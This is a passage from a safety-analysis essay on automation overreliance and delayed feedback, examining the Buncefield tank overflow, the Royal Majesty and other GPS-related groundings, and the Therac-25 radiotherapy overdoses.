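The habit also removed a layer of protection. A supervisor who plans to change tanks at 03:30 has a reason to check the tank then, even if no alarm has sounded, and the alarm is a backup in case the supervisor forgets. A supervisor who has no planned time and waits for the alarm will assume that the tank still has room as long as the alarm is silent.

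One supervisor had asked for a backup safety switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. Supervisors had also brought a small alarm clock into the control room, which they sometimes used to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full. They did not, then, simply trust the equipment too much. Their behaviour fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, in that supervisors could doubt the gauge and still depend on it because they had few alternatives. The clock was a sensible alternative. If someone had set it at 19:00 to ring eight hours later, it would have rung more than two hours before the tank was full, whatever the gauge showed.

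### The gauge that stuck 14 times

Tank 912 returned to service after maintenance on 31 August 2005. Its gauge stuck 14 times between then and 11 December, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle back onto the petrol, which they called "stowing". At other times they called in Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained the gauges, but nobody established why the gauge kept sticking.

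After stowing the gauge, supervisors could see immediately that it was moving again, but not whether it would stick again. If it stuck at random about once a week, a supervisor who freed it at the start of a 12-hour shift would have about a 93% chance of finishing the shift without further trouble. Because the fault was intermittent, a temporary fix looked like a repair, as it did with the autothrottle on the Sriwijaya aircraft.

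No supervisor would have seen the whole pattern, either. There were eight supervisors, usually with no more than two on duty, so each would have been present for only three or four of the 14 episodes if they were spread evenly. Three or four failures in three months could seem like an occasional nuisance, but a count of all the episodes would have shown that a safety-critical instrument was failing about once a week.

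The depot had an electronic defect log, but supervisors did not use it consistently, especially when they had fixed the symptom quickly. The 14 episodes were missing from it, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. The shift handover sheet was designed for a different pipeline and recorded the state of the depot at the end of a shift, not what had gone wrong during it. A gauge that stuck at midnight and was working by morning could easily go unrecorded. Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, identifies the same break in communication between the control room and the operations manager.

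Motherwell was better placed to notice the pattern because its staff received the calls whichever supervisor was on duty. According to the Competent Authority, they never analysed why the depot called them so often or questioned whether the gauge was reliable.

The depot had also received two more serious warnings. In August 2003, the gauge on Tank 903 stuck during filling, and the petrol rose four metres above the reading before the safety switch closed the inlet valve. By then, the tank's floating roof had broken off a fitting that supplied firefighting foam. The two supervisors on duty were also on duty on the night of the explosion. The depot's manager told all the supervisors to make regular checks through the gauging system. A report went to head office, which did not respond, and the High Court could not establish what changes followed, if any. The second warning was the November 2003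 incident, when the safety alarm alerted the supervisor who had assumed that the pipeline had stopped. Apparently, no one reported that incident to head office.

The depot should have learned from the 2003 incidents that a gauge could stick unnoticed and leave the safety switch as the only protection. But because the switch had detected the high level both times, a supervisor who remembered the incidents might reasonably have expected it to do so again.

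The depot failed to learn because nobody put the reports together or found the cause. Late feedback explains little of this failure, since supervisors often learned that the gauge had stuck soon enough to free it, and the 2003 incidents came to light within hours.

### The switch that testing disabled

The safety switch was independent of the gauge. A weight hung from the switch inside the tank, above the petrol. If the floating lid rose far enough to lift the weight, a magnet would move and trigger the switch, which would sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

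A lever on the outside let technicians test the switch without filling the tank. Raising the lever imitated the effect of the rising lid and set off the alarm. Lowering it was useful only if the switch was installed to detect a low level. On Tank 912, a lowered lever disabled the switch. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had intended a padlock to hold the lever in its normal horizontal position between tests.

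TAV did not make the padlock's purpose clear. Motherwell's technicians apparently thought it was meant to prevent tampering, and left it off when they installed the switch in July 2004. After tests, they left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. The last service was in November 2005, so by the night of the explosion the lever had been in one of these states for between 11 days and about six weeks. The same mistake had probably disabled the switch at times during the 16 months before that service. Supervisors had no sign of this while the petrol stayed below the switch.

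Engineers deal with dormant faults by testing the device at regular intervals, a practice called proof testing. The tests provide feedback that normal operation does not, as planted errors can for people who check others' work. The interval between tests determines how likely the device is to be broken when the plant needs it.

Suppose a device fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and technicians test it every τ hours. The probability that it has failed by t hours after a test is about λt, provided this is small. It rises from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next. If the plant needs the device at a random moment, the average probability that it will not work is therefore

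probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ ÷ 2.

If a switch has a failure rate of 0.00001 per hour, it fails about once in 11 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests the average probability that the switch will not work when needed is 0.00001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 4.4%. With monthly tests it is about 0.37%. These figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for the switch at Buncefield.

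The difference matters if the plant needs the device often. The two incidents in 2003 suggest that the depot could need its safety switches about twice a year. At that rate, a 4.4% chance of failure would lead to an overflow about once every 11 years on average, compared with once every 137 years at 0.37%.

The formula assumes that the device does not wear out, that each test finds every fault, and that technicians repair any fault immediately. It also assumes that the test leaves the device working. If a proportion q of tests leave it disabled until the next one, the probability becomes

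q + (1 − q) × λτ ÷ 2.

The table shows how two of these assumptions affect the result. In the last column, tests cannot detect 10% of the faults, which remain hidden until someone replaces the device after ten years.

| Time between tests | Perfect tests | 5% of tests leave the device disabled | Tests miss 10% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.08% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| One month | 0.37% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
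| One year | 4.4% | 9.2% | 8.3% |

Testing weekly instead of monthly cuts the risk by more than three-quarters if the tests are perfect, but makes almost no difference if they are imperfect, because more frequent testing cannot reduce q or reveal a fault that the test does not cover.

Both weaknesses applied at Buncefield. The lever moved the magnet directly, so a successful test did not show that the floating lid would lift the weight. More importantly, the test could cause the failure it was supposed to detect. A technician could raise the lever, hear the alarm, record a pass and then let the lever drop, which disabled the switch. Raising the lever at the next test would make the switch work again. The maintenance record could therefore show only passes for a switch that did not work between tests.

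TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal. The pin was a better remedy than more frequent testing because it prevents the mistake even if the technician does not know what the padlock is for. If a design cannot be changed, a second person can check the position of the lever after each test.

Finding a fault also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the earlier switch on Tank 912 was not working, but the tank stayed in use and nobody fitted the replacement until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank had operated for at least nine months without a working switch. In both cases the fault had been found, and the delay was in management's response.

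The two layers of protection were also less independent than they appeared. Different instruments measured the level, but Motherwell maintained the gauge and also installed and tested the switch. The gauge was unreliable and the switch was disabled, and management never considered these weaknesses together. The Competent Authority pointed out that each weakness made the depot more dependent on the other device.

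### What changed afterwards

The regulators acted on the switch before they had finished investigating. In 2006, according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, they issued a safety alert to operators of similar sites and ordered suppliers of these switches to give users new instructions and labels. They also began inspecting other fuel depots.

In December 2009, the Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG), which brought together regulators, industry and trade unions, published wider standards in *Safety and Environmental Standards for Fuel Storage Sites*. These set minimum controls for sites that store large volumes of petrol, and included guidance on automatic overfill protection and on how people manage operations. *Buncefield Process Safety Report* (Ramsden, 2010) explains that the regulators expected sites to adopt the PSLG's measures where appropriate and practicable.

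In its 2011 report, the Competent Authority repeated a lesson from an earlier refinery explosion in Texas that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring and should not rely on an operator responding to an alarm. An automatic shutdown would protect a depot even if its supervisors were looking at the wrong display window. But because the shutdown sits on standby, it can fail without anyone noticing, so proof testing becomes more important as depots rely less on supervisors.

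### Handover, workload or feedback

The shift handover on the evening before the explosion was poor. The handover sheet showed that Tank 912 was open to the pipeline from Kingsbury, but the sheets did not require an entry for the remaining space or the expected time to fill. The outgoing supervisor apparently did not mention that he had changed the arrangements. The High Court concluded that the incoming supervisor had a "wholly muddled understanding" of the depot's operations throughout the night.

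This was a failure of credit assignment as well as communication. When a colleague reported that a tank seemed to have split, the supervisor correctly suspected Tank 912 but thought a different pipeline was filling it. He diverted that pipeline, and petrol kept pouring from the tank. The mistake probably made little difference to the explosion, because the vapour had already spread and ignited about two minutes later. The lack of a planned time for changing tanks was more serious, because it left the supervisors waiting for an alarm.

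Workload made careful monitoring harder. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts with no fixed breaks, usually five in a row, and with overtime they sometimes worked 84 hours in seven days. The operations manager had offered to resign shortly before the explosion because of the pressure. The supervisors had resisted the appointment of a colleague who would have reduced their overtime pay. The Competent Authority treated these pressures as an underlying cause, but did not find that fatigue explained why nobody noticed the static reading.

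The official investigation gave more weight to the feedback loop than the High Court did. Its report identifies the lack of effective fault logging, and of maintenance that reliably responded to faults, as two of the most important management failures behind the explosion. The High Court emphasized the lack of a proper system for filling tanks. But it was deciding which company was liable, and it did not examine the safety switch's failure in detail because of how the parties argued the case.

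The Competent Authority's ranking is persuasive. If someone had repaired the gauge, the "high" alarm would have sounded at 03:29, almost two hours before the tank was full. A working switch would have closed the valves by about 03:55. Either device, if working, would probably have prevented the overflow even with tired supervisors and a bad handover. A better handover would have helped only if the supervisors had acted on it.

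## Shipping: the grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. (Miles at sea are nautical miles, of 1.85 km.) The grounding injured nobody but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The officers had been navigating by a false position for about 33 hours, much longer than the error at Buncefield lasted. Correct information was available on the ship throughout.

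### From satellites to estimates

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June. Its GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals and sent it to the autopilot, which corrected the heading whenever wind or current pushed the ship off its planned track. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) found that the antenna cable separated from its connector about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver recovered briefly, then permanently lost the satellite signals at about 13:12.

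The ship's GPS receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which starts from the last known position and adds the distance travelled in the direction of the ship's heading. This method does not account for sideways drift. The ship was heading north-north-west and the wind came from the east-north-east, almost exactly from the side. The autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned track while the ship drifted away from it. The error grew by an average of only half a mile an hour, reaching 17 miles after 33 and a half hours.

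The receiver did mark its data as invalid, and its manufacturer, Raytheon, assumed that other equipment would read the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to do so. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position, not to send estimates. The industry's data standard gave the companies no agreed way to signal that a receiver of this type was using dead reckoning.

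The officers could also have learned of the change from the receiver. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm, and then displayed the letters SOL and DR for as long as the failure lasted. But the letters were small, and the estimated coordinates looked the same as real ones. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The installer had not used the receiver's connection for a loud external alarm.

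The fault was therefore hidden at the console but visible in the chart room, where the officers went every hour to copy the coordinates onto a paper chart. They testified that they knew what the letters meant but never saw them during the voyage. A printer at the back of the bridge was also recording courses of 197° and 000° while the ship was steering about 336°.

### Checks that relied on the same receiver

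The officers and the autopilot checked the position repeatedly, but almost every check depended on the receiver that had failed.

| Check | Source of the information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's position alarm | The receiver's dead reckoning, compared with the autopilot's own | No difference |
| Off-track alarm | The receiver's position, compared with the planned track | On track |
| Hourly marks on the paper chart | Coordinates copied from the receiver | On track |
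| Captain's visits to the bridge | The paper chart and the electronic map | On track |
| Chief officer's report of the first buoy | A radar echo, identified by the displayed position | On track |
| Second officer's report of the second buoy | The displayed position alone | On track |

The autopilot continually estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from its estimate by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship drifted, and the alarm did not sound.

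A check is informative only if its result would probably be different when the position is wrong:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the position is right ÷ chance of agreement if it is wrong).

Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the displayed position is right. Coordinates copied from the receiver will match the electronic map whether they are right or wrong, so the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after 30 marks on the chart. An independent instrument might agree with the displayed position 95% of the time when that position is right and 1% of the time when it is wrong. One agreement would raise the odds to 95,000 to 1, and a disagreement would be a strong warning. Lu and Yin's participants faced a similar problem when a model's answers matched theirs because both made the same mistakes.

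The ship had a Loran-C receiver, which calculated position from radio stations on land and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The navigator said he would expect Loran-C and GPS to agree within a mile near Bermuda and within about 500 metres near the US coast. At half a mile an hour, the drift would have exceeded a mile after about two hours. Loran-C was less accurate near Bermuda, but by noon the next day the gap between the two positions would have been more than 11 miles.

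The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because if the error had grown steadily, the ship would have been about 14 miles from its displayed position by 17:00. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The second officer said he used Loran-C only as a backup in case GPS failed, but he had little chance of noticing a failure without comparing the two.

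### What earlier voyages had taught the officers

The officers had seen the GPS fail before, but those failures were obvious. Obstructions or atmospheric interference sometimes disrupted the signal, which made the map on the radar screen jump and usually set off the position alarm. The crew called this "chopping" and had learned by trial and error how to keep the map usable for the few minutes it generally lasted.

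From this experience, the officers learned that when the GPS was unreliable, an alarm would sound and the map would jump. That was true when the receiver sent erratic satellite positions, but not when it sent smooth estimates. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, the setting where the officers learned the lesson did not match the one where they applied it. The letters SOL and DR had also appeared during chopping, so the officers may have learned to ignore them as a sign of a brief nuisance.

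The NTSB describes the officers' reliance on the alarm as a "primary/backup inversion", a term from earlier aviation research. The letters on the receiver were the main sign of a failure, and the alarm was the backup. The officers relied on the backup alone when they waited for the alarm instead of checking the receiver, much as the supervisors at Buncefield filled tanks until an alarm sounded.

In February 1995, the company had moved the GPS antenna to reduce interruptions in the signal, and complaints fell. Afterwards, the antenna cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it. Investigators could not establish why the cable separated, so it is unclear whether moving the antenna to fix the obvious failures contributed to the hidden one. Either way, fewer interruptions would have given the officers more reason to trust the GPS.

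Training did little to correct these lessons. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, had joined on 1 May and had been standing watches alone for less than three weeks. He had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and operating it under supervision for three weeks, with no simulator sessions or test. The manufacturer sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line had not bought them. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the company, noted that he had trained in routine conditions and so probably had very little experience recognising malfunctions.

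The officers needed practice with a receiver that had failed quietly, which more routine voyages would not have given them. An instructor could have provided this practice in port by disconnecting the antenna.

### Mistaking one buoy for another

As the ship approached Boston, the officers reached their first landmarks after more than 500 miles of open sea. The captain asked the chief officer three times about the BA buoy, which marked the entrance to the shipping lanes. At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar echo at the time, distance and bearing he expected for the buoy. The ship passed the source of the echo at 19:20, 1.5 miles away, but glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. He told the captain that he had detected the buoy by radar, and the captain did not ask whether he had also seen it.

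The echo was probably the AR buoy, which lay 15 miles from BA in almost exactly the direction the wind had pushed the ship. The line between the two buoys was nearly at right angles to the ship's course, so a ship that had drifted 15 miles sideways would pass AR just when its officers expected to pass BA, and on the same side. An hour or two more or less of drift would have put the echo in a noticeably different place.

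Looking for the buoy was a much better check than copying the coordinates again, because a ship in the wrong place would usually have found no buoy at the expected position. The chief officer was unlucky to find one, but he also stopped before completing the check. He could not identify the buoy from its echo, but after dark he could have identified it from its light. BA flashed four times every 20 seconds, and AR once every 2.5 seconds. He later explained that the displayed GPS position had made confirmation seem unnecessary, so his check on the GPS relied on the GPS itself.

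At the 20:00 change of watch, he did not tell the second officer how he had identified it.

### Two hours of contrary evidence

The officers could already have discovered the error by checking Loran-C or the small letters, but nothing outside the ship obviously contradicted the map until the next watch, when several things did.

| Time | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 20:30 | A lookout reports a yellow light, and then both lookouts report high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports |
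| 20:42 | A fishing vessel radios a cruise ship at a position far west of the shipping lanes | No confirmed reply |
| About 21:45 | The second buoy, BB, has not appeared | The second officer tells the captain he has seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report |
| 22:20 | The ship veers suddenly | The second officer takes over the steering |
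| 22:25 | The ship grounds | – |

The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lanes and generally too far away to be seen from them. The radar would have shown the island if the second officer had increased its range from 6 to 12 miles. The NTSB did not blame him for failing to answer the radio call, which did not sound urgent, was mixed with conversation in Portuguese, and gave a position far from where he believed he was.

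He testified that he had reported seeing the buoy, though he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have failed to pick it up. The captain had asked about the buoys to check the ship's progress, but the answer he received was based on the GPS. At about 22:00 the captain visited the bridge, asked again, looked at the chart and the map, and left satisfied.

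The officers normally set the depth alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for use in port. At the normal setting, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The second officer's behaviour is a clear example of automation bias, because he favoured the map over evidence that contradicted it. Late feedback cannot explain his behaviour, since the lookouts reported the lights to him within moments of seeing them.

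### Overreliance and interface design

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first in its finding of probable cause. It also cited their training, the design of the system and its operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. It wrote that the officers were, "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display", and concluded that the ship would probably not have grounded if the automation had suited the people using it.

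The officers' trust was based on more than three years of good service, but that record was too short to justify abandoning an inexpensive check. Suppose an officer compares the two receivers hourly on a 41-hour passage, at $2 per comparison. Suppose also that the comparisons catch 90% of hidden failures, and that one hidden failure in ten would otherwise lead to a $7 million grounding. The comparisons would then cost $82 per passage and save money if a hidden failure occurred more than about once in 7,700 passages. Even after 300 passages without a hidden failure, a rate of 1 in 100 would still be plausible, which is far above that threshold.

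The check was also convenient once an hour, when the officers plotted the position in the chart room, where both receivers were. On this evidence, the finding of overreliance is fair.

But three watch officers and the captain missed the same letters, which suggests that the design, rather than one person's inattention, was the main reason the change went unnoticed. A loud external alarm would have alerted whoever was on watch within seconds of the failure. An autopilot that checked for the invalid mark would have displayed a warning at the console. Either change would have worked with the same officers and training, whereas better habits would have worked only if the officers had kept them up on every watch. The design explains why the error stayed hidden in the open sea, but the second officer's decisions matter more in the last two hours.

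Delay in the strict sense explains little, because an officer could have read the letters within seconds of the failure, or at the latest during the next hourly visit to the chart room. The officers lacked the experience that would have made them look, because failures from which they could have learned to make the Loran-C comparison were rare. A ship five miles off track in the open ocean meets no obstacle, and an officer who skips the comparison on a normal voyage suffers no consequence.

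### The Rosco Poplar

A similar failure nearly grounded a ship 27 years later. On 4 May 2022, the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of Bond Reef, in Australia's Great Barrier Reef, instead of passing about 1,500 metres away. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland* (2024) traced the error to one GPS unit, probably its antenna.

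The fault began between 02:18 and 02:35 and lasted until about 03:12, when the unit lost its position altogether and alarms sounded. By then the displayed position was 1,704 metres from the real one. Unlike the Royal Majesty's receiver, this unit kept presenting its positions as valid, so the crew had no equivalent of the small letters. The ship's recorder showed that the unit's accuracy figure and its count of visible satellites stopped changing at 02:17:40. As with the stuck gauge at Buncefield, equipment that checked for an unnatural lack of change might have caught the fault.

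The ship carried three GPS units, but a switch allowed only one at a time to supply both electronic charts, both radars and the system that broadcast the ship's position. This arrangement met international standards. At 03:01, the second mate checked the position using the distance and direction of a lighthouse, but he took both measurements from the electronic chart. The chart was using the false position, so the ship appeared to be on its planned track.

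The ship was being directed by a local pilot who had made 1,684 earlier passages through this channel. He had brought a portable unit with its own GPS and believed it was working independently, but once he plugged it into the ship's system, it displayed the ship's position data instead of its own. As the fault grew, he adjusted the heading to bring the displayed position back to the track. He attributed the apparent drift to the tide, which was actually flowing almost directly against the ship.

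Independent evidence was again available from 02:35, when the radar echo of another ship was visibly separating from the position that ship was broadcasting. By about 02:56, the Rosco Poplar had entered the red sector of a navigation light, which marks unsafe water. The pilot noticed the red light at 03:11 and turned away. The captain had watched another light move until it was almost straight ahead, but did not ask the pilot what it was.

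The traffic service on shore also depended on the position the ship broadcast. When the GPS recovered and the ship's position jumped to the edge of the reef, the service's computer correctly warned of a possible grounding. After a long run of plausible false positions, the correct one looked wrong to the operator, who took the warning for a system error and did not reach the ship for 23 minutes. The delay did no harm because the ship had already passed the reef.

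The pilot's employer required him to use radar and visual checks, and assessors had found no deficiencies on his four assessment voyages since 2015. This was weak evidence of good practice. The ATSB examined 490 assessments of coastal pilots and found no unsatisfactory results. Two of the 30 assessors had recorded 58% of all deficiencies in only 7.7% of the assessments, more than 16 times their colleagues' rate per voyage. Pilots received prompt feedback on their navigation, but its content depended largely on the assessor.

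### A fault that sounded the alarm

After the Royal Majesty grounded, the NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them. A Swedish case shows the limits of that remedy. On 22 October 2023, the ferry Marco Polo lost its GPS position at 02:00, and several alarms sounded over about ten minutes. The crew acknowledged them all but took no further action. The electronic chart had switched to dead reckoning and showed the change only in small text at the side of the screen. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority (SHK) describes what followed in *MARCO POLO* (2025).

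The alarms coincided with a change of watch. The departing officer had seen similar problems before and assumed that his replacement knew what to do. The replacement thought the fault affected only one radar. The ferry drifted west of its route and struck a shoal at 05:13. It continued and ran aground again at 05:24. The chart still showed the ferry in water 30 metres deep, so the captain concluded that he had lost propulsion and was drifting. When a rescue coordinator told him an hour later that he appeared to be aground, he replied that the chart showed deep water. In a second call, the coordinator asked him to check the position on a paper chart, and he accepted the correction.

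A second GPS receiver had worked throughout and supplied the position that the ferry broadcast, so the coordinator could see where the ferry was. The crew could have switched the navigation system to this receiver. The alarm had promptly alerted them that something had failed, but it had not given them a shared understanding of which displays they could no longer trust.

The cause was an old receiver whose software had reset its date to 2004. Investigators found no record of interference with satellite signals in the area. The distinction matters because deliberate interference is now a common problem for shipping. *Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety*, a special report by the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation, draws on a survey of 300 captains. According to GPS World's account of the report, interference affects hundreds of vessels daily, and news media linked at least two collisions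 and groundings in 2025 to it.

One suspected case is the container ship MSC Antonia, which grounded in the Red Sea in May 2025. gCaptain reported that a British maritime security service had warned of GPS interference there the day before. According to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, commercial analysts believe counterfeit signals gave the ship a false position, but its operator has not confirmed this. The explanation is plausible but is not an official finding. The Marco Polo also grounded off a country whose waters had seen GPS disruptions in recent years, and investigators had to examine its equipment to establish that the fault was in its own receiver.

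## Radiotherapy: the Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses of radiation to six patients in the United States and Canada. Three died from complications of the overdose, though one of the three already had terminal cancer. The beam did its damage within seconds, but clinics took between a few hours and about 14 months to recognise what had happened, and they usually kept using the machine in the meantime.

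There was no official investigation of the overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, so some dates are missing.

### Two treatments from one beam

The Therac-25 treated tumours near the skin with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy, so X-ray treatment needed an electron current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did. A beam of that strength is dangerous if the target and filter are not in its path.

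A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The electron position held magnets that spread the beam and a sensor that measured the dose. The X-ray position held the target, the filter and another sensor. In a third position, called the field light, a mirror and a lamp showed staff where the beam would fall. This position had no sensor because the designers expected no beam there.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25. Its earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if something was wrong. On the Therac-25, AECL left much of this protection to software that one programmer had written, partly from older code. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL apparently left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion and did not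 justify the figure.

### Two faults in the software

The fault behind two accidents in Tyler, Texas, depended on how fast the operator typed. Most patients needed X-rays, so she sometimes typed "x" out of habit when the prescription called for electrons ("e"). She would reach the bottom of the screen, notice the mistake, move the cursor up to correct the letter, and return to the bottom.

When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program treated the prescription as complete. It loaded the beam settings for X-rays, then took about eight seconds to adjust the magnets that steer the beam, checking for corrections only at the start. If the operator finished her correction within those eight seconds, another part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed electron mode, and the program never compared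 the turntable's position with the beam settings.

A different fault caused an accident in Yakima, Washington, in 1987. Leveson and Turner explain that the program used a number to record whether it still had to check the turntable, with zero meaning that no check was necessary. During setup, the program added one to this number several hundred times. The number was stored in a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the program skipped the check, and the beam could come on with the turntable still in the field-light position.

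Both faults required an action at a particular moment, so ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal them. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first known accident. Even if none of them had received an overdose, the true overdose rate could still have been as high as one patient in 170, at 95% confidence.

The older Therac-20 had the same editing fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that the fuses on his machine blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. He traced this to the unusual ways beginners edited the screen. The hardware's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so nobody was hurt, but years of safe use were therefore weak evidence that the software was safe.

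### Why the display showed too little

The machine measured dose with ion chambers, which detect the electric charge that radiation releases in a gas. The concentrated beam produced more charge than the chambers could measure, so they saturated and gave a low reading.

In the March 1986 accident at Tyler, the operator requested 202 units and the display showed that the machine had delivered six. The prescribed dose was 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, in less than a second. In the 1987 accident at Yakima, the turntable was in the field-light position, where there was no chamber to measure the beam, and the console showed no dose.

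This masked fault was especially dangerous because the low reading suggested that the patient still needed most of the treatment, whereas a normal reading would have led the operator to stop. Low readings were also believable because users had found other problems that made the machine deliver 10% to 30% too little radiation.

### How long recognition took

| Overdose | First sign of injury | When the clinic recognised or suspected an overdose | When AECL accepted that the machine was at fault |
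|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, 3 June 1985 | Heat at once, then reddening | About two weeks later, but without an explanation | More than nine months later; exact date unknown |
| Hamilton, Ontario, 26 July 1985 | Burning at once, with pain and swelling by day three | Three days later | Within six days, but it blamed a switch |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Striped reddening after a session | About 14 months later | Date unknown; it ruled out the machine in February 1986 |
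| Tyler, 21 March 1986 | Shock and heat at once, with intense reddening | Three weeks later, after the next accident | About three weeks later |
| Tyler, 11 April 1986 | Burning at once | The same day | Two days later |
| Yakima, 17 January 1987 | Burning at once, with a skin burn that day | Within days | Within nine days |

In five of the six accidents, the patient felt the injury immediately and told someone. The woman in Marietta told the technician "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was impossible. Feedback in these five cases therefore arrived within minutes, but staff took longer to recognize the overdoses because they did not believe that the machine could have caused the injury.

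The 1985 accident at Yakima best illustrates a delay in the injury itself. The patient's skin reddened early, but the tissue beneath it did not die until six to eight months after the overdose. Her dose was probably much lower than the one at Yakima in 1987, so the early signs were milder and easier to attribute to other causes.

### Other explanations for a burn

Radiotherapy often reddens the skin, so a burn did not immediately suggest an accident. In Marietta, the patient's oncologist first attributed the redness to her disease or to a normal reaction, and her doctors kept sending her for more treatment on the same machine. About two weeks after the overdose, the clinic's physicist saw a matching burn on her back, as if the beam had passed through her. Staff could now see that radiation had caused the burns, but they had never seen an overdose of that size, and they had no record of the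 session because the printout feature had been off.

The staff at Yakima investigated carefully. The stripes on the patient's hip suggested the slotted trays that held blocks in the beam, but by the time the staff decided that the reaction was abnormal, someone had thrown the trays away. They ruled out chemotherapy because it would have affected other treated areas and would not have left stripes. When they learned that the patient slept with a heating pad, they X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the pattern. They recorded the cause as unknown.

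They gave little weight to the machine as a possible cause because AECL had modified it three months earlier and told customers that the changes had made it at least 100,000 times safer. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, with such an improvement, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

Such a figure can strongly affect a diagnosis. Suppose the staff would originally have thought an overdose and some other cause equally likely. If they accept the unsound claim that overdoses have become 100,000 times rarer, the odds become 100,000 to 1 against an overdose. Even if stripes are 1,000 times more likely after an overdose than from another cause, the odds are still 100 to 1 against, so staff who reason correctly would still think an overdose unlikely.

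In March 1986, a doctor in Tyler examined the patient within minutes and suspected an electric shock. An engineering firm then tested the machine and found no electrical fault. This should have made an overdose more plausible, but AECL had said that an overdose was impossible, and the machine's calibration was normal. The clinic put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator treated another patient after correcting an "x" to an "e".

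This time the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, stopped using the machine immediately and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They eventually reproduced the fault by editing quickly. An AECL engineer tried the next day but couldn't reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

Prompt recognition helped Hager because the evidence was still available. It would have been much harder to reconstruct a few keystrokes at Yakima a year later. The clinics faced a worse credit assignment problem than laboratory participants who get late results, because the clinics were also losing the records and memories they needed to solve it.

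### What the operators learned

The Therac-25 could respond to a problem with a "suspend" or a "pause". A suspend required the operator to reset the machine and re-enter the treatment. After a pause, the operator could continue up to five times by pressing P. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the 1993 investigation, reports that error messages often consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain.

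These messages were common, and most had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 malfunctions on some days, attributed to low doses. One operator who had treated an overdosed patient testified that such messages no longer made much impression on her. Her instructors had also taught her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

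When operators saw a message and pressed P, the treatment almost always finished normally. This prompt feedback led them to ignore later messages. Investigating each message for five minutes would have taken 3 hours and 20 minutes on a day with 40 messages, while other patients waited. If a clinic had 20 pauses a day on 250 working days a year, and one pause in 10,000 accompanied an overdose, its staff would see a dangerous pause about once every two years.

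The error message at Tyler, "Malfunction 54", did not make the danger clear. A sheet on the machine described it only as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant that the dose was either too high or too low. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work. The machine also classed the problem as a pause, the less serious category. In March, the operator pressed P as usual, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to find help.

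The operator's decision was reasonable given what she could see. Asking the patient how he felt would have been a better check, but he was in a shielded room, and she could see and hear him only through a camera and an intercom. That day the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she had only the dose display, which was wrong.

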